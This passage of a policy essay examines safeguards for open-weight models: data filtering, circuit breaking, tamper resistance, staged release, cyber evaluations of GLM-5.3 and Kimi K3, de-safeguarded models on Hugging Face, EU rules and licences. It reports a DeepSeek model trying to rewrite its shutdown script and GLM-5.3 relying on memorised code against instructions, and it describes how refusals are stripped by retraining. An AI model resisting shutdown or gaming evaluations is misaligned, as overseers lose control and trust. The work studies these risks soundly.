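A user can also supply missing knowledge without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each question along with the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well.

How much this matters depends on what the user can find. Someone who already has the right paper could read it without a model, so the model adds less, though it might still explain the paper to a person who couldn't follow it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that lacks knowledge of virology might likewise search in the wrong places. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

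A second method, circuit breaking, did stop the models from using the supplied papers. It trains a model so that its internal signals become scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the papers.

### Fields of knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems to work for some kinds of harm and not others. Casper and colleagues conclude in their review that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives more lasting protection than removing a simple tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering out a narrow scientific topic didn't give very lasting protection either.

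O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this happens because knowledge depends on particular documents more than tendencies do. Knowledge of how a particular virus spreads is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't easily work it out. Tendencies don't require precise facts, since a model can learn to insult people from almost any argument on the internet and needs no special knowledge to agree to a request. Two other teams found that models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise and avoid it.

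This limits what filtering can do about the problems most users face. Filtering might keep a model from helping with a biological weapon, but it won't make the model kind to someone in distress. Some vendors also filter for other kinds of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing personal data and sexual content before training, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

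Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model because it could read real attack commands. A model that had never learned about attacks would have been little use to the company, however safe it was to publish. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Making refusals costly to undo

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its safeguards hard to remove. In one version, developers repeatedly simulate an attacker's attempt to retrain the model during training, then adjust the weights so that the same attempt achieves less. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of hostile retraining a model withstands before it starts to comply with harmful requests.

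By that measure, inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues could find from independent testers was resistance to only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found such defences weaker than first reported. Defences that survive repeated retraining also tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

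Even an accurate count of retraining steps is a poor guide to the time and money required. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that enough retraining will undo any safeguard. The aim can only be to make removing a safeguard burdensome.

For open weights, that aim runs into another difficulty. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note, people with few skills don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. Suppose 1,000 people are able to defeat a safeguard, and it is so tedious that each has only a 0.5% chance of doing so and sharing the altered model. The chance that at least one does is:

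1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The safeguard would deter almost everyone from removing it and still fail. Making removal harder does delay it, and may discourage people from altering models that few others want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of these techniques, including filtering, among the main gaps in the evidence.

### Testing before publication

No safeguard is reliable once the weights are published, so vendors have good reason to look for faults while they still hold the only copy. In a staged release, a vendor first lets selected outsiders test the model, then perhaps offers it as a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if no serious faults are found. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release or training for tamper resistance in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, though six mentioned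 some safety filtering of training data.

Vendors have since become more interested. Tse and colleagues' framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sorts models into three zones. A green model can be released with open weights. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or downloads limited to approved users. A red model stays unpublished. Z.ai has already delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while security partners tested it.

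DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model now needs separate approvals for the hosted service and for release as open weights. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest model people can already download and with the leading hosted models.

Separate approvals for the hosted product and the weights make sense because the two can behave very differently. Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. It tried to in 12% of trials with the vendor's filters on and in 40% without them. The weights come without the filters, so testing only the hosted product would understate the risk of publishing the weights.

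Vendors also need to test what other people could turn the model into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained two internal copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its safety advisory group concluded that neither copy reached the company's "High" risk threshold. But such a test covers only the methods the vendor thought to try.

A test is useful only if the vendor can still act on the result, and the vendor's options change sharply on the day it publishes the model.

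| What testers find | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies too readily | The vendor can retrain it and test again | The vendor can publish a better version, but old copies remain |
| The model knows too much about a dangerous field | The vendor can filter the data and train again from scratch, or keep the model hosted | Nobody can remove the knowledge from existing copies |
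| A tester misuses the model | The vendor can end that tester's access | The vendor has no access to end |
| The model finds flaws in widely used software | The vendor can wait while others fix them | Defenders have to work faster than attackers |

The second row is the expensive one because a mistake in filtering may show up only after a long training run. Few vendors will want to pay for another run, and they will be under strong pressure to call the result acceptable, especially if a competitor is about to publish.

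Casper and colleagues describe some intermediate stages between closed and open weights. A vendor can let outsiders retrain a model on its computers, using any data they choose, to see what they would turn it into. It can also send users part of a model and keep the rest on its servers, though users might reconstruct the missing part, and the constant exchange between the two parts slows the model down. A vendor can use these arrangements to delay releasing the weights or as a substitute for releasing them.

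### Whether the user still owns the model

If a safeguard works and users can't remove it, somebody else has permanently decided part of what their copy of the model will do. That may be justified when the model could endanger other people, but it conflicts with the promise that open weights put the user in charge. Both ideas appear in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which describes the company's Inkling models as ones "anyone can own, run, and customize" and also supports research into separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

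The conflict is clearest when the safeguard works against the model's owner. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes a defence by deception, in which a model that has lost its safeguards gives answers with fatal flaws. The defence met its targets on seven of eight models, where between 51% and 90% of the answers in one set of tests contained such a flaw. One of the seven gave flawed answers 45% of the time even without the defence. This might frustrate a poisoner, but a toxicologist who had removed the refusals for good reason could also get a confident, wrong answer from a model on her own computer, with no sign that the error was deliberate.

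It is less obvious whether missing knowledge limits ownership. One view is that it doesn't. Every model lacks some knowledge, and few people would say a library wrongs its readers by not stocking a book. Hartford's complaint about refusals was that the model argues with its owner, and a model that never learned virology doesn't do that. It can also use whatever information its owner supplies, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did with the research papers. Circuit breaking, by contrast, stops a model from using a document its owner has supplied, so it is much more like a refusal.

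The opposite view is that a deliberate gap in a model's knowledge limits the owner more than a refusal does. The vendor left the material out to prevent certain uses, and the owner may find restoring it harder than removing a refusal. A gap is also harder to notice. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered medical questions anyway, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A user who didn't know about the filter might take that for ordinary incompetence, or believe it. Filtering can also remove topics other than weapons. A government could have the vendor filter information about a massacre out of the training data for its citizens' models, and removing refusals wouldn't restore that information.

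The first view seems right about a narrow gap that the vendor has announced. An owner who knows that a model lacks virology can choose another model or add documents, and most people would miss little of what was removed. The second view is right about gaps that are broad or secret. Publishing the training data would let users see what is missing, but even researchers committed to openness may hold something back. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code, but not the documents they had removed, in case someone misused them. A vendor could reasonably withhold such documents too and still publish which subjects it filtered and how much it removed.

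The model's answers could alert users to the gap. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. After this training, the word-filtered model declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals on other subjects. The document-filtered model did worse, declining ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A vendor could use such training to make a model respond with a notice that it was never taught a field. An owner could remove the notice, but would then get only the model's guesses.

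## What modified open models have done so far, and who answers for them

No known safeguard stops a determined owner from altering an open-weight model, so the risk depends largely on how capable these models are and what people do with them. By late 2026, the best open-weight models could carry out serious computer attacks in tests, and thousands of altered models were available for anyone to download. Offenders have used altered image models to make child sexual abuse material on a large scale, but investigators have publicly traced few serious cyberattacks to open-weight models. The law mostly deals with whoever causes the harm and imposes very few duties on the person who altered the model.

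### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted models at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can use the delay to fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

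The institute used two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to a few that require ten years' experience in security. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as two hosted models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main simulation, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, and nothing happened when a model did something that would normally set off an alarm.

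Cost also matters, because an attacker can try again after failing. At advertised prices, one full attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably get less far.

The institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American hosted models, which they tested with the vendors' outer safeguards switched off (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models got past step 28. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write exploits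 (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, a worrying result that the averages obscure. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). But ten attempts are too few to estimate that chance reliably, and failed attempts on a guarded network might expose the attacker.

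### GLM-5.3

In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find software flaws by practising in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia AI was not a neutral observer, because it had worked with Z.ai on a framework for such decisions.

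Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these safeguards, only the training is included in the weights, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once they had them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

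Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as useful to defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If Z.ai tested the public versions of those two models, the vendors' filters may have lowered their scores.

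CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic published its own analysis twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but that defenders could benefit too.

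Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives more of Anthropic's figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April. The difference could easily be chance. On a harder test using open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

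The figure of 64% to 100% received a lot of attention, but it probably matters less than the results on ability. It compares the refusals built into a downloadable model with all the protections around a hosted one. That reflects what an attacker faces, but it is weak evidence of which company trains better refusals. Better refusals wouldn't have helped much. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 somewhat harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

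Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells hosted models, and *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) points out that many businesses prefer open ones partly because they usually cost less. Any rule that slowed the release of open-weight models would probably help Anthropic's sales.

But others have confirmed much of what Anthropic found. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular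 gave the model 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. Spotting a change to remembered code is much easier than finding a flaw that was there all along. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Memory doesn't explain the browser attacks, because those flaws were new.

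It is less clear that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it 6 to 7 months behind the best hosted models on Epoch's index of cyber ability. A gap of that size in August would put it level with models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and GLM-5.3 may be closer to the frontier at that than at other parts of an attack.

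### Lambert's reply and what followed

Nathan Lambert answered the warnings on 6 October in an essay called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". The weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then, and that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as "an acceleration" of the existing risk rather than a new kind of danger.

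A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", followed a few weeks later. Some of the flaws were in GitLab, a widely used service for storing code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He didn't attribute the disclosures or the theft to GLM-5.3.

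The disclosures are hard to interpret. A sudden increase might mean that defenders are using AI well, because somebody can now fix each published flaw. But publication also tells attackers where to look, and a small company may take months to install a fix. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the one Epoch found, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the website.

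He was right that some of the warnings were exaggerated. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". If GLM-5.3 had been enough to cripple public infrastructure within weeks, people would have noticed even if no one could trace the attacks to a particular model. The lack of traced attacks is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime. A gang that runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers sends no requests to Z.ai, and the victim sees only the intrusion. Criminals also need time to learn to use a new tool.

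In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe was already more worried about the earlier model. He thinks most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single difficult task, so a moderately skilled assistant that helps with many tasks in private could change it more than a brilliant exploit writer. On this view, the first sign would be an increase in ordinary break-ins, which investigators would find especially hard to attribute to a model.

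### Altered models on Hugging Face

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that somebody else has already modified. In November 2026, the publication Transformer counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards.

That number is a rough guide to supply. People often republish one altered model in several compressed versions for smaller computers, so the number of distinct models is lower. Uploaders also choose their own tags, so the count leaves out altered models without those tags, and a tag doesn't prove that the refusals are gone, as Halloran's tests showed. It also gives no information about how many people use the models, or whether those users are novelists, security researchers or fraudsters.

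Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving children, sexual content made without consent, harassment and malware, among other things. When the company finds a problem, it can add a warning, restrict who can download the model, remove the model or ask the uploader to make changes. The policy mostly covers harmful content and uses, so a general-purpose model that simply refuses less doesn't obviously break it.

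This approach makes sense for a site that can't know what each download is for, but Hugging Face has applied the policy unevenly. In 2022 it disabled a text model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, after many researchers objected. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face for making pictures of specific real people. Users had moved them there after another site banned such models. A model that imitates one person's appearance has a more obvious risk of abuse than a chatbot without refusals, and that person probably never agreed to it.

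Stricter moderation on large hosting sites would stop some casual users, though uploaders could go elsewhere. These sites are still among the few places where someone can intervene after a vendor has published a model's weights.

### The harm on record

The clearest evidence of harm from altered open models concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, examined one dark-web forum in 2023 and found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in a single month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders used image models they could download and run privately, and some had retrained them on pictures of children who had already been abused.

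AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse followed, and the IWF identified 3,440 of them in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Those figures cover all AI tools, so they don't show how many of the videos came from altered open models. But the material harms children whichever model made it. Making it didn't require a model anywhere near the frontier, so a safeguard aimed only at the most capable models would have missed this harm.

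Hosted models also have a substantial record of misuse. People used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a spying campaign in which Claude did most of the work, aimed at about 30 targets, and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites a September 2026 disclosure that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

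| Harm | Model used | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images on a dark-web forum | Downloaded image models, some of them retrained | Analysts found the images |
| Sexualised photographs on X | Hosted Grok | Users posted the images in public |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Hosted Claude | Anthropic detected it |
| Spying on about 30 targets | Hosted Claude | Anthropic detected it |
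| Automated attack on Taiwan's government | Open-source agents, which can run on either kind of model | Outside researchers investigated |

The table lists more cyberattacks with hosted models, but this doesn't show that hosted models are more dangerous. Anthropic detected both Claude cases because the attackers were using its service. It could then ban the accounts, warn the victims and publish what it had learned. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own computers, there might have been no public report.

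Analysts can count abuse images without knowing who ran the model, because the images circulate. The record is therefore most complete for harms that leave visible products. The attack on Taiwan's government that Axios mentions is ambiguous because the program directing an agent can be open source while the model behind it is hosted.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act gives most duties for a general-purpose model to its "provider", usually the company that trained it. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they are among the most powerful.

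Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing as the test. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original:

computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original training

If the modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the most powerful group and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes, but if the model is in the most powerful group, the modifier must also assess and reduce serious risks.

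Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than the threshold. Suppose a vendor trained a model on 15 trillion word pieces. The computing needed to train the same model further is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so a modifier would have to use about 5 trillion pieces to become a provider. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million in their longest attempt to teach a filtered model dangerous biology. A modifier could train this model on almost 17,000 times as much text before reaching the threshold, and editing out refusals takes far less computing than such training.

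A harmless product can cross the EU threshold for modified models. In March 2026 the maker of the programming tool Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind its Composer 2 model had gone into the base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. By that estimate, the company used about three times as much computing on its changes as Moonshot used on the original, which is nine times the threshold.

The test is reasonably good at identifying companies that have in effect built a new model, and it spares a hospital that slightly retrains a model the paperwork required of a large vendor. It is a poor measure of danger because a tiny change can remove all of a model's refusals. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first and said it might revise its approach. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

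The duties on providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Criminal law can focus on a model's purpose instead. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to make child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. The offence would cover someone who retrains an image model on pictures of abused children, however little computing they used. This approach works because such a tool has hardly any legitimate use. Chatbots that don't refuse requests have many legitimate uses, so a similar law against them would catch hospices and crime novelists as well as criminals.

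### What a licence can do

Vendors can also set conditions in a model's licence, though some licences set almost none. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people modify and sell the model as long as they keep certain notices. Removing the model's refusals doesn't breach the licence.

Other licences forbid particular uses. Meta's Llama licence prohibits uses such as violence, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, banned using it to exploit or harm children and required anyone who distributed an altered version to impose the same ban. These terms are unlikely to have deterred people who made abuse images, since they were already risking prison.

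To enforce a licence, the vendor first has to find out who broke it, which is hard because a downloaded model sends no information back. The vendor then has to persuade a court, perhaps in another country. Its case may be uncertain because a licence usually rests on copyright, and courts haven't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. The vendor might still use contract law against someone who accepted the terms, but this is harder if the person got the weights from a third party.

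Licences work much better on identifiable companies with assets. A business that sells a product built on Llama has to think about lawsuits and customers who ask what it is running. A vendor can also ask a site such as Hugging Face to take down a version that breaks the licence, without suing anyone. But licences allow the vendor to act without requiring it to, and the victim of a fraud usually can't enforce a contract between the vendor and the fraudster.

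### The House chairmen's report

In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. According to The Record, a news site that covers security, the chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker among the companies. They warned that replacing the models later could take years. They want the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

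The report combines several dangers that need different remedies. One is that a Chinese vendor might have trained a hidden fault into a model. American companies can't rule that out by inspecting the weights, so it is reasonable to keep such models away from power stations. Another danger is dependence on Chinese vendors. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides, but it could lose access to the next version.

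A ban on Chinese models also needs a rule for when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. If an American company modifies Kimi K2.5 using three times the original computing, the result may still contain a fault from the original. A strict rule covering every model derived from a Chinese one would rely on tests of a model's origin, which heavy retraining can defeat, while a looser rule would let contractors use the same weights under an American name.

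None of this would do much about misuse, because federal contracting requirements don't reach criminals. Lawfare argues that governments should rely less on guardrails and export bans and do more to secure their own systems and those of private companies. The chairmen's other proposal could make misuse a little easier. Strong American open models would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones, but anyone could download and alter the American models too.
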